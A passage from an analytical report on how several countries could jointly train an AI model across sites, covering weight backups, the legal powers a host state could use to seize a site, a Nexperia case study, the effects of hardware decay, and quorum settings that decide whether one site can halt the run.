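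Governments would also need backups of each country's layers somewhere outside that country, in case it leaves. At 12 bytes per weight, a checkpoint takes 6 TB for A's layers and 1.5 TB for each other country's. If the countries store all the checkpoints in one place, whoever controls that place has the whole model. Transforms do not help, because the partners can resume the run only from five checkpoints that fit together. Encryption is more useful here than during training, since nobody computes with a backup. The partners could divide the key among themselves with Shamir's method and recover it only after an accident.

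Testing can create further copies of the weights. Developers check a model's abilities during training, and Pluralis published benchmark scores for its model while the run was under way. Testers can assemble the weights in one place or send every question through the whole pipeline. The second option is slow because a language model writes one token at a time, and A cannot begin the next token until E has produced the previous one. With 10,000 km between sites, signal travel alone would take a quarter of a second per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take more than four minutes. At 2,000 km it would take 50 seconds. Long and colleagues cite a speed of up to 6 tokens a second for Petals, an existing system that runs a 70-billion-parameter model on scattered machines.

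Safety testers may also want to examine the weights themselves. Long and colleagues concede that their method prevents this and could help people who want to run harmful models without interference. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour together, but this would not replace inspecting the complete weights.

Reinforcement learning makes the delay a bigger problem. A single answer may be tens of thousands of tokens long, and at a quarter of a second per token, an answer of 30,000 tokens would take about two hours. The sites could work on many answers at once to keep the chips busy, but each update would have to wait for the answers or use older ones. Giving the complete weights to the sites that generate the answers would be much faster, but the weights would then no longer be divided after pre-training.

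The partners face the same choice again when the model is ready for use. They can keep running it across five countries and accept slow answers, or they can install complete copies in data centres near the users. Each copy would put 2 TB of readable weights on some state's territory. Even if the model stays divided, customers can collect its answers and train another model to imitate them. Long and colleagues also cite earlier work in which researchers recovered a layer of a commercial language model with a limited number of ordinary queries.

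## How a host state can take control of a site, and what law offers against it

However the partners divide the model, each host state has a building full of expensive chips that its police can reach. Many governments already have laws that would let them take control of such a site, some within days. The partners' legal remedies are slower and mostly lead to compensation.

### Five forms of control

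The five forms below differ in what the state takes and in how much the partners would notice.

| Form | What the state does | Owner afterwards | Effect on the site's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalisation | transfers the shares or assets to itself for good | the state | continues if the staff and passwords stay |
| Requisition | takes the use of the site for a limited time | unchanged | serves the state's purposes |
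| Management order | directs the managers or replaces them | unchanged | continues under new instructions |
| Compelled access | orders someone to hand over data, keys or weights | unchanged | continues, and the partners may not know |
| Closure | cuts the power, seals the building or destroys the equipment | unchanged | stops |

Nationalisation often requires a new act of parliament, but one can pass within days. In February 2008 the British government introduced the Banking (Special Provisions) Bill on a Tuesday, Parliament passed it by Thursday, and the state took ownership of the bank Northern Rock on Friday. The Act required the valuer to ignore the state support that had kept the bank operating, and he later decided that the shareholders should get nothing.

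France's Defence Code lets the Council of Ministers requisition the use of any goods or services by decree when there is a present or foreseeable threat to, among other things, activities essential to the life of the nation. The requisition power in the US Defense Production Act of 1950 lapsed in 1953, but the Act still lets the president order companies to accept contracts that he considers necessary for national defence and to fulfil them before all others. The US government could use this power to put its own training job first at an American site. The joint run would then lose access to the chips even though nobody had seized the building, and the partners could not claim damages from the operator, because the Act protects companies that obey such orders.

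Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers review a deal that gives someone control of a sensitive company or asset. The review takes 30 working days, which ministers can extend by 45. They can make an interim order during the review, and a final order can appoint a person to run or supervise the business. However, the Act applies only to a change of control, so it would not cover a site whose owner and users had stayed the same. Parliament can fill such a gap quickly. On a single Saturday in April 2025, it passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act, which lets ministers direct a steelmaker's managers and, if the managers refuse, enter the steelworks by force and run it. The Act left British Steel's shares with its Chinese owner, Jingye.

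Compelled access is the hardest form of control to detect. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and doesn't require a court order. The operator's home state may have similar powers. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 makes providers under US jurisdiction hand over customers' data in criminal investigations even if they store it abroad. At a site like Batam, where an American company runs the computers in Indonesia, both governments could therefore send orders to the same administrators.

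Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make emergency regulations that take effect at once and can allow property to be confiscated or destroyed, with or without compensation. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though the government can make new ones. An emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Some governments might argue that an uncontrolled AI system meets that test.

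### Compensation instead of return

International law allows a state to expropriate foreign property on its territory. Most investment treaties require the state to act for a public purpose, without discrimination, to follow due process and to pay compensation, usually at market value. If the state doesn't pay, the foreign investor can take it to arbitration.

Arbitration is slow compared with the five-country run, which takes 100 days. Venezuela took over the American company ConocoPhillips's oil projects in 2007, and arbitrators awarded the company $8.7 billion in 2019. Venezuela's attempt to have the award annulled failed in January 2025, and ConocoPhillips was still trying to collect the money that year.

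An award also rarely returns the property. The ICSID Convention, the treaty behind the World Bank's arbitration centre, requires its member states to enforce an award of money as if their own highest courts had ordered it, but it does not require them to enforce an order to return property. In 1977 an arbitrator ordered Libya to restore the rights of two American oil companies. Libya refused, and the companies settled for $152 million worth of crude oil.

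At the price of the Batam site, country B's 37,500 H100-equivalents would cost about $1.2 billion. If B seized them and eventually paid full compensation, it would in effect have bought a data centre without the owner's consent. The model is harder to value. If B copies the weights and leaves the site alone, the partners keep both but lose exclusive possession of the weights. Arbitrators normally ask whether the state has deprived the investor of substantially all the value of its investment, and B could argue that it has not.

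Governments that share a run may not have access to investor-state arbitration, because the ICSID Convention covers disputes between a state and a national of another state, and a government is not a national. A state-owned company can sometimes bring a claim if it acts commercially. The partners would therefore do better to own their sites through companies or to write their own arbitration clause into the project's treaty.

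A host could also invoke the national security exception in many investment treaties. In 2011 India cancelled a satellite project's lease of radio spectrum, saying it needed the spectrum for military and social purposes. In 2016 a tribunal accepted the security argument for 60% of the spectrum and held India liable only for the rest. A government that seized a site to obtain a model for its armed forces would have a similar argument.

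### Buildings the host may not enter

The partners could instead try to remove the site from the host's authority. The 1946 convention on the privileges and immunities of the United Nations makes UN premises inviolable and protects UN property from search, requisition, confiscation and expropriation, wherever it is and whoever holds it. International organisations usually obtain similar terms from their hosts in a headquarters agreement, such as the one CERN has with Switzerland. If the five countries founded an organisation to own the chips and the model, each could sign such an agreement as a host, and all five forms of control would then be unlawful without the organisation's consent.

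Under a 2017 treaty, Estonia keeps copies of important state registers in a "data embassy", a set of servers in a government data centre in Luxembourg, so that its records would survive an attack on Estonia. The treaty exempts the premises from search, requisition and seizure by creditors, and Luxembourg's officials may enter only with Estonia's permission. Luxembourg is not known to have tried to enter, so the protection remains untested. Protecting these copies is also easier than protecting a shared training run would be, because Luxembourg has little reason to want another country's land register and Estonia would still have the originals if Luxembourg broke the treaty.

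States have broken the older rules that protect real embassies. After students occupied the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice ordered Iran to return the building and release the hostages. Iran freed the hostages more than a year later in a negotiated settlement and never returned the building. In April 2024 Ecuadorian police stormed Mexico's embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice-president, although no war or revolution was under way.

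Inviolability also does not extend beyond the building. Most data centres depend on a public electricity grid and on cables that cross the host's land. An agreement can oblige the host to keep both working, but the host could still cut them off without entering the site. The agreement would mainly help the partners by making this an unambiguous breach that they could respond to. If an ordinary company ran the site, the host could present the same act as routine regulation.

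### Nexperia

A dispute over Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, shows how a management order works when the business also operates in another powerful state. The Chinese company Wingtech owns Nexperia, which makes simple chips for cars and household appliances. According to the think tank Bruegel, Nexperia produces 110 billion chips a year and covers 40% of the European car industry's needs.

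Nexperia makes its wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips, in Hamburg and Manchester. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then package and test the chips. The head of the Chinese subsidiary says in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* that about 70% of shipments came from a single plant in Dongguan, China, before the dispute.

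On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. He believed that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a Chinese company of his own. The order prohibited changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year. It also allowed the minister to block or reverse company decisions while normal production continued (Dutch government, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the Act sets no criteria for using these powers, which seems to give the minister wide discretion.

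American policy added to the pressure. The Dutch order came a day after the United States extended its sanctions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Dutch Seize Chinese-Owned Chipmaker in First Use of 1952 Law* (2025).

Separately, at the request of Nexperia executives, the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended Zhang in October, appointed a director with the deciding vote, and put all but one of the shares under a trustee. Wingtech still owned the company but no longer controlled it. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says the government had no part in the court's action.

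China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that Honda had to stop making some cars. China lifted the ban after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in late October, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after 50 days.

The company remained divided. Its Chinese arm complained that the head office had interrupted wafer shipments to Dongguan. Nexperia replied that it hadn't stopped shipping wafers altogether and was selling some directly to customers. Nexperia (2026) later accused the managers in China of ignoring instructions, refusing to pay other parts of the group, misappropriating company seals and opening unauthorised bank accounts. These are one side's accusations, but both sides agree that the Dutch head office has lost control of the Chinese plants.

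Each half has since tried to build the production stage it lacks. Nexperia China began looking for other sources of wafers in the last quarter of 2025. By July and August 2026 it had reached early production on wafers made with Chinese manufacturers, and it expected its three main product lines to be supplied entirely within China by the end of the year, according to the subsidiary's own head. The Dutch side is adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines, and with outside firms.

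Nexperia removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts from 1 October 2025 and booked one-off losses of $1.18 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Revenue for 2025 fell by only 1%, to $2.04 billion, but this is a poor measure of how well the company copes without Dongguan because it includes nine months before the removal.

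The lawsuits are also split between China and the Netherlands. China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company. Nexperia (2026) responded that the freeze concerned shares in Chinese subsidiaries and did not affect its daily business. On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to stop interfering with Nexperia and to withdraw two of its claims in China. Most of the obligations carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to a total of €300 million, according to the Wingtech filing in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

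Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold* notes that Wingtech has also reportedly begun arbitration against the Netherlands under the China-Netherlands investment treaty. Wingtech puts its damages at more than $8 billion, but lawyers quoted in Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* doubt that it will get the full amount. Meanwhile, Nexperia is suing Wingtech, which puts that claim at $2 billion. Reuters' *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages* describes Nexperia as still "fractured along national lines". The officials appointed by the Dutch court are sounding out investors for a stake in Nexperia but say that they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's holding. There was no settlement at the start of December 2026, fourteen months after the order.

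### A divided company and a divided run

Nexperia's Dutch head office owned the Chinese subsidiaries and so still had legal control of them, but the managers in Dongguan had the plant, the seals and the bank accounts, and no Dutch court could send police there. A state that takes over a business with stages in several countries gets only the stages on its own soil. Whoever controls the other stages can hold up the finished product until the state finds replacements for them. In Nexperia's case, both sides were taking about a year or more to find them. The Dutch government intervened to keep chips available to Europe, but Europe had fewer chips for some weeks afterwards.

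Withdrawing the order did not undo the damage either. Both governments reversed their main measures within two months, but by then each half of the company had reason to distrust the other and had begun to replace it.

A training run with partitioned weights most closely resembles Nexperia. If B seizes its site, it gets an eighth of the layers and can't use them without the rest, much like a packaging plant without wafers. The comparison fails with DiLoCo because every site holds a replica, so B would have the complete model. China could allow chip shipments to resume by lifting its export ban, but nobody can verify that B has deleted a copy of the weights.

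A pipeline stops within one training step if it loses a stage, whereas carmakers had some stocks and could look for other suppliers. The Dutch order lasted fifty days, which is half the length of the five-country run. But the partners can replace a lost stage much faster than a chipmaker can. Nexperia China needed at least six months to get new wafers into early production. B's part of a checkpoint is 1.5 TB, which takes 25 minutes to send over an 8 Gbit/s link. If the other four have an up-to-date copy outside B, they can load B's layers onto their own chips and continue more slowly.

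AI chips would be harder to replace than Nexperia's components. Nexperia's products are simple, and Chinese factories could produce substitutes for its wafers, but few companies can make advanced AI chips. A country that breaks with its partners may also lose its suppliers.

### Losing a site to a third state

All these laws and treaties concern the host, but another state can also destroy a site. In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. It advised customers to move their work to other regions. Neither host government had acted against Amazon, and an agreement with either one to make the buildings inviolable would not have prevented the strikes.

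The law of war protects civilian buildings, but a building loses that protection if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. A site that trains a model for the partners' armed forces could well meet this test. An enemy might then have a legal argument for attacking the site, and its military reason for doing so would grow with the model's importance.

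Splitting the run reduces the damage from one attack but gives an enemy more places to hit. Suppose each country has a 2% chance of losing its site to an attack during the run, independently of the others. With everything in one country, the partners have a 2% chance of losing the whole cluster. With five sites, the chance of losing all of them is negligible, but the chance of losing at least one is almost 10%. If the run cannot continue without every site, splitting it makes an interruption almost five times as likely. If the five countries are military allies, the risks are not independent, because a war that reaches one of them may reach the others.

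## What a host state gains by seizing one site

A host state that seizes a site in the five-country run gains the chips, the files and possibly the staff. The files are easy to keep, but the chips wear out and the staff may leave at once. The calculations below assume that the partners disconnect the site immediately but cannot disable its chips remotely, and that the state can read the files.

### What the state would find

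With DiLoCo, country B's site holds a full replica of the model:

| Item | Amount at B's site | Value after the partners disconnect |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 37,500 H100-equivalents | falls as hardware fails |
| Latest weights | 2 TB | lasts until better models overtake them |
| Adam's running averages | 8 TB | lasts as long as B continues this run |
| Training text | 21 trillion tokens, about 85 TB | lasts |
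| Code and settings | small | lasts for this run, without updates |
| Logs | small | useful to people who know the run |
| Staff | whoever stays | uncertain from the first day |

B would have little trouble finding current weights. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a system in which each learner copies its model after every step into the memory of the CPUs next to the AI chips. If someone cuts the site's power during the raid, that copy is lost and B has to go back to the last checkpoint on disk. The synchroniser's running sum of past updates may be abroad, but B doesn't need it to continue alone with ordinary training.

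B has a bigger shortfall in training text. To finish the run from day 60, it needs another 68 trillion tokens, but its own portion has only 21 trillion, and it has already used 13 trillion of those. It would have to train on its portion about three times or collect more text. It can download public text again, but it cannot get its partners' private data.

Outsiders can take over a run if they have the right files. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes an experiment that started from a downloaded copy of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and its optimizer state, both saved at the end of the first phase of training. The experiment then ran all the later phases independently, which was possible because the institute had published the data and settings for each phase. The five partners could make this harder by sending each site the material for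 a later phase only when that phase begins.

Logs and code are less useful without experienced engineers. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta deals with chips that make silent calculation errors. In one case, 32 out of 2 trillion weights jumped to very large values, and engineers found the faulty server by working out which machine had held those weights. Such investigations took from several hours to several days, and seven servers caused 37 interruptions. A new team with the same logs would probably take longer.

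A government can order technicians to stay, but it can't easily make them do good work or bring back those who have left. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames Russia's widening technological gap on emigration, the war in Ukraine and sanctions. He also reports that many Iranian technology entrepreneurs gave up after members of the elite expropriated successful companies. Nebius, a Dutch company set up by a founder of the Russian search company Yandex, shows how much a country can lose when such people leave. In 2025 it introduced a supercomputer with more than ten times the capacity of Russia's most powerful machine, according to The Moscow Times (2025). These examples concern whole industries over several years, so they are only loosely relevant to a state that needs a few dozen engineers for 80 days.

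### How long it takes to finish the run

If the seizure happens on day d, the remaining work would take all five countries together 100 − d days. A country or group with a fraction s of the chips needs (100 − d)/s days. The table gives this time in days after the seizure.

| Day of seizure | A alone | Partners without A | B alone | Partners without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 160 | 160 | 640 | 91 |
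| 60 | 80 | 80 | 320 | 46 |
| 95 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 6 |

If B seizes its site on day 60, its former partners finish on day 106, six days late. B finishes on day 380, by which time the others may have trained a better model. If A seizes its site on day 60 instead, each side has half the chips and finishes on day 140.

A small host benefits especially from waiting before it seizes its site. Between day 60 and day 95, the partners do seven eighths of the training that goes into B's replica. Waiting those 35 days saves B 280 days of work.

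If the model's layers are divided among sites, the same seizure gives B only an eighth of the model. Based on the earlier estimates for rebuilding the rest, near the end of the run B would need 383 to 767 days instead of 40, and A would need 67 to 167 days instead of 10.

These times assume that each chip does as much useful work after the seizure as before, which could change depending on how A organises its chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulates clusters whose chips each fail once a year, more than three times the rate implied by Meta's estimates. At that failure rate, a site with 150,000 chips, the size of A's, spends 72% of its time on useful work if every failure stops the whole site, 88% if it can drop the faulty part and continue, and 96% if it runs four separate learners. The original run, with eight learners, would also achieve 96%. A's chips therefore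 do as much useful work as before if A keeps its four learners, but its 80 days become 107 if it merges them into one job that stops at every failure.

B's smaller batches are less of a worry. Working alone, B would process about 12 million tokens per step instead of 96 million, but the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) found in small-scale tests for a family of Japanese models that smaller batches gave better results for the same number of tokens. Working alone could also save the extra computation that several replicas may need.

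### What an unfinished model can do

Either country can benefit from the run without finishing it. By day 60, the partners have put 6×10^26 operations into the model, more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of Grok 4's training. The unfinished model would probably be stronger than anything B could train alone in a reasonable time.

*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could write usable instructions for practical tasks, such as selling a share in an apartment. An open OLMo model with seven billion weights got 8.39% of the instructions right after 60% of pre-training, compared with 10.43% at the end. The partly trained model had four fifths of its final score, although both scores are low and the model is tiny by frontier standards.

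A checkpoint from the middle of a run also performs worse than it could after the same amount of training. Developers usually reduce the step size towards the end of training so that the weights settle near good values instead of jumping around them. *EvoLM* (2025) compared checkpoints taken after 20 or 40 billion tokens with models that had completed their full schedule on the same number of tokens. The checkpoints were consistently worse on general tests and in mathematics.

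A state that seizes such a checkpoint can carry out this last phase itself. The LLM-jp-4 developers kept the step size constant during most of the run. To get a finished model, they made a copy and lowered its step size to zero, while the main run could continue unchanged. For their smaller model, this took 100,000 steps after 3 million, a thirtieth of the work done so far. At that ratio, A could turn its replica from day 60 into a finished model in 4 days, and B in 16. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) describes 20% of training as a common length for this phase, which would take A 30 days and B 120. In LLM-jp-4's tests, longer phases gave better models. The result would be weaker than the model the partners had planned, but B would have it in 16 to 120 days instead of 320.

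Some abandoned models are useful even without this step. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) studies a model with 600 million weights whose training stopped for good at 64% of its schedule. Its developers no longer have the cloud account they trained it on. The model still learned to use tools by default, which a larger, fully trained relative did not.

An unfinished model is also a good starting point for new tasks. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) took checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 1.4 billion weights, and trained them on a reasoning task that gradually became harder. The checkpoint from step 100,000, about 70% of the way through pre-training, needed about a ninth as much computation to reach a given level as the checkpoint from step 1,000, and it got much further with the same amount. The experiment did not include the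 finished model, so it does not show how much the last 30% would have added.

### What later training adds

A state that seizes its site on day 60 or day 95 would also have to manage the phases after pre-training by itself. The contents of *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a later model in the OLMo family, show a typical order:

1. pre-training on a very large collection of text
2. midtraining on a smaller, selected collection
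3. training on long documents
4. supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers
5. preference tuning, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers
6. reinforcement learning

These phases can improve a model more than the rest of pre-training would. In the tests by Chang and colleagues, midtraining raised a one-billion-parameter model's score from 1.59% to 6.39%. Reinforcement learning aimed at the same skill added more than ten points in each of three models, while the last 40% of pre-training added two points in the OLMo model. The same automatic judge scored the answers in training and in the final test, so some of the gain from reinforcement learning may come from learning what the judge rewards. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) also reports consistent gains from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, after the model had been through both kinds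 of tuning.

B would therefore do well to stop pre-training early and spend its chips on the later phases. It could also use other data centres on its territory, since Kryś and colleagues note that these phases work well with limited communication. But B needs good examples, test problems and people who know how to design rewards, and the coordinator may have all of these. Chang and colleagues also found that better base models were still better after reinforcement learning, so the missing pre-training would still put B at a disadvantage.

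The seized model would also lack safety training. Developers usually wait until after pre-training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, so a checkpoint from pre-training would continue a text about making a weapon as readily as any other text. Many governments would not mind this, since they want a model that obeys them. The danger is greater for everyone else, because B might deploy the model in a hurry, or thieves might copy it from a site that has just lost its security staff.

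With 32 chips per copy, B's site could run more than 1,100 copies of the model at once. The weights fill at least 25 chips with 80 GB of memory each, and the rest leave room for the text the model is working on.

### How fast the hardware fails

The value of the seized chips depends on repairs. Meta had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on a training job with about 32,000 AI chips. Hardware problems, most often in the chips' memory, caused 78% of the interruptions. At the same rate, B's site, with about 4,700 servers of eight chips each, would have about 11 interruptions a day. Meta still spent 95 to 97% of the time on effective training, but it could quickly replace or repair faulty machines.

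Many interruptions do no lasting damage. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures, cites ByteDance data in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures, and a study of 256 chips in which it fixed 73%. In the remaining cases, the hardware had to be reset, repaired or replaced. At Meta's rate of about 7 interruptions a month per 100 servers, between 2 and 5 servers out of 100 would need one of these each month.

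*The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports the same range for an older IBM cluster, where about 2% of servers crashed each month on average and as many as 5% in the worst case. The main cause was the board that holds the AI chips, which the manufacturer usually had to repair or replace. IBM keeps about 10% of its servers in reserve. If B had a reserve of that size but no manufacturer support, the reserve would run out in five months at the lower rate and two months at the higher one.

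The next table shows how much of the site would still work if B never repaired a server:

| Time after the seizure | 2% lost a month | 5% lost a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 94% | 86% |
| 6 months | 89% | 74% |
| 1 year | 78% | 54% |
| 2 years | 62% | 29% |

This is pessimistic in one respect, because technicians can reset some servers and build one working machine out of two broken ones. But newer hardware may fail more often. *Leto* cites a study in which H100 chips had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors as older A100s. Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips, which is almost three times the failure rate per chip in its smaller job.

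A few failed chips can also idle many working ones, because chips that share a single layer have to run together. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) simulates this and finds that tripling the failure rate from Meta's Llama 3 run could reduce availability to 80%. The simulation assumes most repairs take three to five days, which a country without a supplier could hardly manage.

Even so, hardware failures would barely protect the partners from A. After a seizure on day 60, with losses of 2 to 5% a month, A would need 82 to 86 more days to finish the run instead of 80, and B would need 360 to 463 instead of 320. After a seizure on day 95, failures would delay B by only a day or so.

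### Power, cooling and firmware

The equipment around the chips may fail sooner. Malik (2026), in *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, reports that training strains batteries, generators and cooling systems because all the chips raise and lower their power use together. After only months or even weeks, operators have sometimes had to replace the batteries that smooth out these swings. Someone involved in financing data centres told her that some sites were running only about 80% of the time. At that rate, A's 80 days would become 100 and B's 320 would become 400. But batteries and pumps are easier to buy than AI chips. B could also reduce the strain by running meaningless calculations whenever power use drops, as some operators already do.

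Losing software support matters less at first, because a working run does not need a new version. The most common fault in IBM's cluster was a slow connection inside a server, and a restart fixed it at least 95% of the time. Other faults need a fix from the manufacturer. Salpekar and colleagues describe a firmware bug that stopped some of Meta's solid-state drives from accepting new data. Meta's automatic systems could detect and remove the affected servers, but B would keep losing drives to such a bug until it obtained corrected firmware.

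### Russia's data centres after 2022

Russia is the best-documented case of a large country whose data centres lost their suppliers. Hewlett Packard, Dell and IBM suspended business there after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Moscow Times (2022) reported that by April the social network VK was asking the government to help it buy tens of thousands of servers. Data Center Dynamics reported that Rostelecom, the country's largest provider of digital services, stopped developing new data centres around Moscow because it lacked equipment. In *Vital Microchip Sanctions Will Hit Russian Computing Power Hard*, Urusov (2023) expected Russia's computing power to keep shrinking, because its chip designers depended on factories in Taiwan and no Russian factory could make modern server processors.

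Growth suffered well before existing sites did. www1.ru (2026), citing the Russian business outlet RBC, reports that breakdowns in older data centres surged only in the second half of 2025, more than three years after the suppliers left. They affected about a fifth of commercial data centres, mainly small and local ones with equipment 10 to 15 years old. Two large operators said they had found substitutes. *Data Centers in russia Are Failing En Masse* (2026), from the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, lists batteries, diesel generators and cooling systems among the failing parts. Ukraine has an interest in presenting the damage as severe, but the list fits what Malik reports about AI data centres elsewhere.

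Lomonosov-2, a supercomputer that Moscow State University has had since 2014, was still among the world's 500 fastest in June 2025, but it had fallen from 329th to 495th in two years, according to TOP500. The ranking is weak evidence of how reliably the machine runs, but it shows how a computer can lose importance simply because others build faster ones.

Russia found new suppliers, mostly in China. According to a Wall Street Journal analysis in To Vima, China and Hong Kong supplied 22% of Russia's imported AI chips and other advanced parts in 2021 and, more recently, 92%. The Insider found that other parts arrive through shell companies with no website or telephone number. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, describes a university supercomputer worth at least $37.4 million. Its Nvidia parts reportedly came through a Chinese intermediary under the invented brand name "SOLAR PEAK".

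B's prospects therefore depend on who its former partners are and who will replace them. With a friendly supplier of boards and batteries, B could probably keep most of the site working for several years. Without one, it would lose half the servers in roughly 14 to 34 months at the loss rates above. B could still run the model on the remaining servers, because each copy needs only 32 chips and a broken server stops one copy instead of the whole job.

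## Whether one site can halt the run by withdrawing

"Halting the run" sometimes means only that a host state switches off the site on its own territory, which any host state can do with or without seizing it first. It can also mean stopping the shared run, so that the partners can't continue without the site that left, or disabling a site in another country, which requires a remote kill switch.

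Switching off one site stops the shared run only if the other sites lose something they cannot replace in time. With most training methods, they lose only chips and some training text, and the run continues more slowly.

### Training in lockstep

In ordinary data-parallel training, the sites exchange gradients after every step, so if country B's site stops responding, the other four have to wait. Avraham and colleagues write that with standard training software, the exchange hangs until it times out, and then the whole job ends. Any single site can therefore stop the run, if only for the moment.

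The others can take B off the list of participants and restart soon afterwards, because each of them has a full replica and a recent checkpoint. Large developers do much the same after ordinary breakdowns. Meta's training of the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. B's withdrawal would be a similar interruption, except that the run would permanently lose B's chips. As with a seizure, the partners would finish about six days late if B left on day 60, and 40 days late if A did.

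Some training software can continue without a restart when a server drops out. INTELLECT-1 trained in five countries on up to 14 nodes, or servers with eight chips each. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how each node sent a signal every two seconds, and the software removed any node that had been silent for six. If a node failed while the others were averaging their updates, the software tried again without it. The run used the original, synchronous form of DiLoCo, in which the nodes wait for each other, but the software was designed so that they would wait only seconds for a node that had left.

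### The quorum

Decoupled DiLoCo has an explicit setting for how many sites must take part. Before each merge, the synchroniser waits until at least K of the M learners have reported, where K is the quorum. It then merges their updates and gives the missing learners a weight of zero. A single learner can therefore halt the run by withdrawing only if K equals M.

K is the minimum number of learners needed for a merge, regardless of which countries run them. For example, country A might run four of the eight learners while four other countries run one each. With K = 8, any country can stop the merging by leaving. With K = 5, A can still stop it alone, because only four learners would remain, but the other countries would all have to leave together. With K = 4, A can stop it only if another country leaves too.

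Engineers have good reasons to choose a low K. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* uses K = 1 by default. In one test, eight learners ran at different speeds on two generations of Google's chips. With K = 8, the fast learners had to wait for the slow ones, and the system spent 84% of its time on useful work. With K = 1 this rose to 100%, but the model's average score on text benchmarks fell from 54.4% to 51.4%, because the synchroniser often merged the update of just one learner. Adding a grace window solved this. Once the quorum is complete, the synchroniser waits a little longer for other learners, as long as this delays no learner. The score then rose to 55.3% with no loss of working time, so the best setting in this test gave no learner a veto.

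Governments might still choose K = 8 for political reasons. If the run lost as much time as this test did, it would take 119 days instead of 100, though sites with identical chips would lose less. A power failure in E would also stop the merging, just as a decision by E's government to withdraw would.

Such a veto would not be secure either, because whoever runs the synchroniser can change K from 8 to 7 and continue without B. The partners could require a signed message from every country before each merge. A missing signature would prove that B had not consented, but the others could still run a version of the program that doesn't check for it.

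### Tests with failing chips

Douillard and colleagues reported in 2023 that DiLoCo still worked well when workers became unavailable during training, and that it could use workers that joined later. However, Prime Intellect's *State-of-the-Art in Globally-Distributed Training* (2024) noted that nobody had tested the method on models with more than 400 million weights.

Decoupled DiLoCo, a later paper from Google, simulates much harsher conditions. The table shows its results for 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so one fails about every 26 seconds. Goodput is the share of the cluster's time spent on useful work, and uptime is the share of time in which at least part of the cluster is training.

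| Learners | Goodput | Uptime |
|---|---|---|
| 1, and every failure stops it | 27% | 27% |
| 1, elastic | 58% | 59% |
| 2 | 70% | 90% |
| 4 | 82% | 99% |
| 8 | 88% | 100% |
| 16 | 93% | 100% |

An elastic learner pauses to reorganise itself, then continues without its faulty part. With eight learners, only the one with the fault has to pause. The failures did little harm to a five-billion-parameter model trained with eight learners. It averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, the same as without failures, and 58.6% on image benchmarks, compared with 58.8% without failures.

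These results are weaker evidence about losing a country than they seem, because the simulated failures hit chips at random. Uptime stays at 100% because such failures almost never disable all eight learners at once. A government that withdraws removes all of its chips at once, which in A's case would disable four of the eight learners, and its allies may leave with it.

The simulated chips also come back after a while, so a goodput of 88% describes a cluster that constantly loses and regains chips. B's withdrawal would leave the partners with a similar share of their chips, 87.5%, but the loss would be permanent, and ordinary failures would add to it. A learner that has been away for a long time copies the current weights and optimizer state from a healthy learner, then returns to its own portion of the training text. If B leaves permanently, the run may also lose B's portion of the text.

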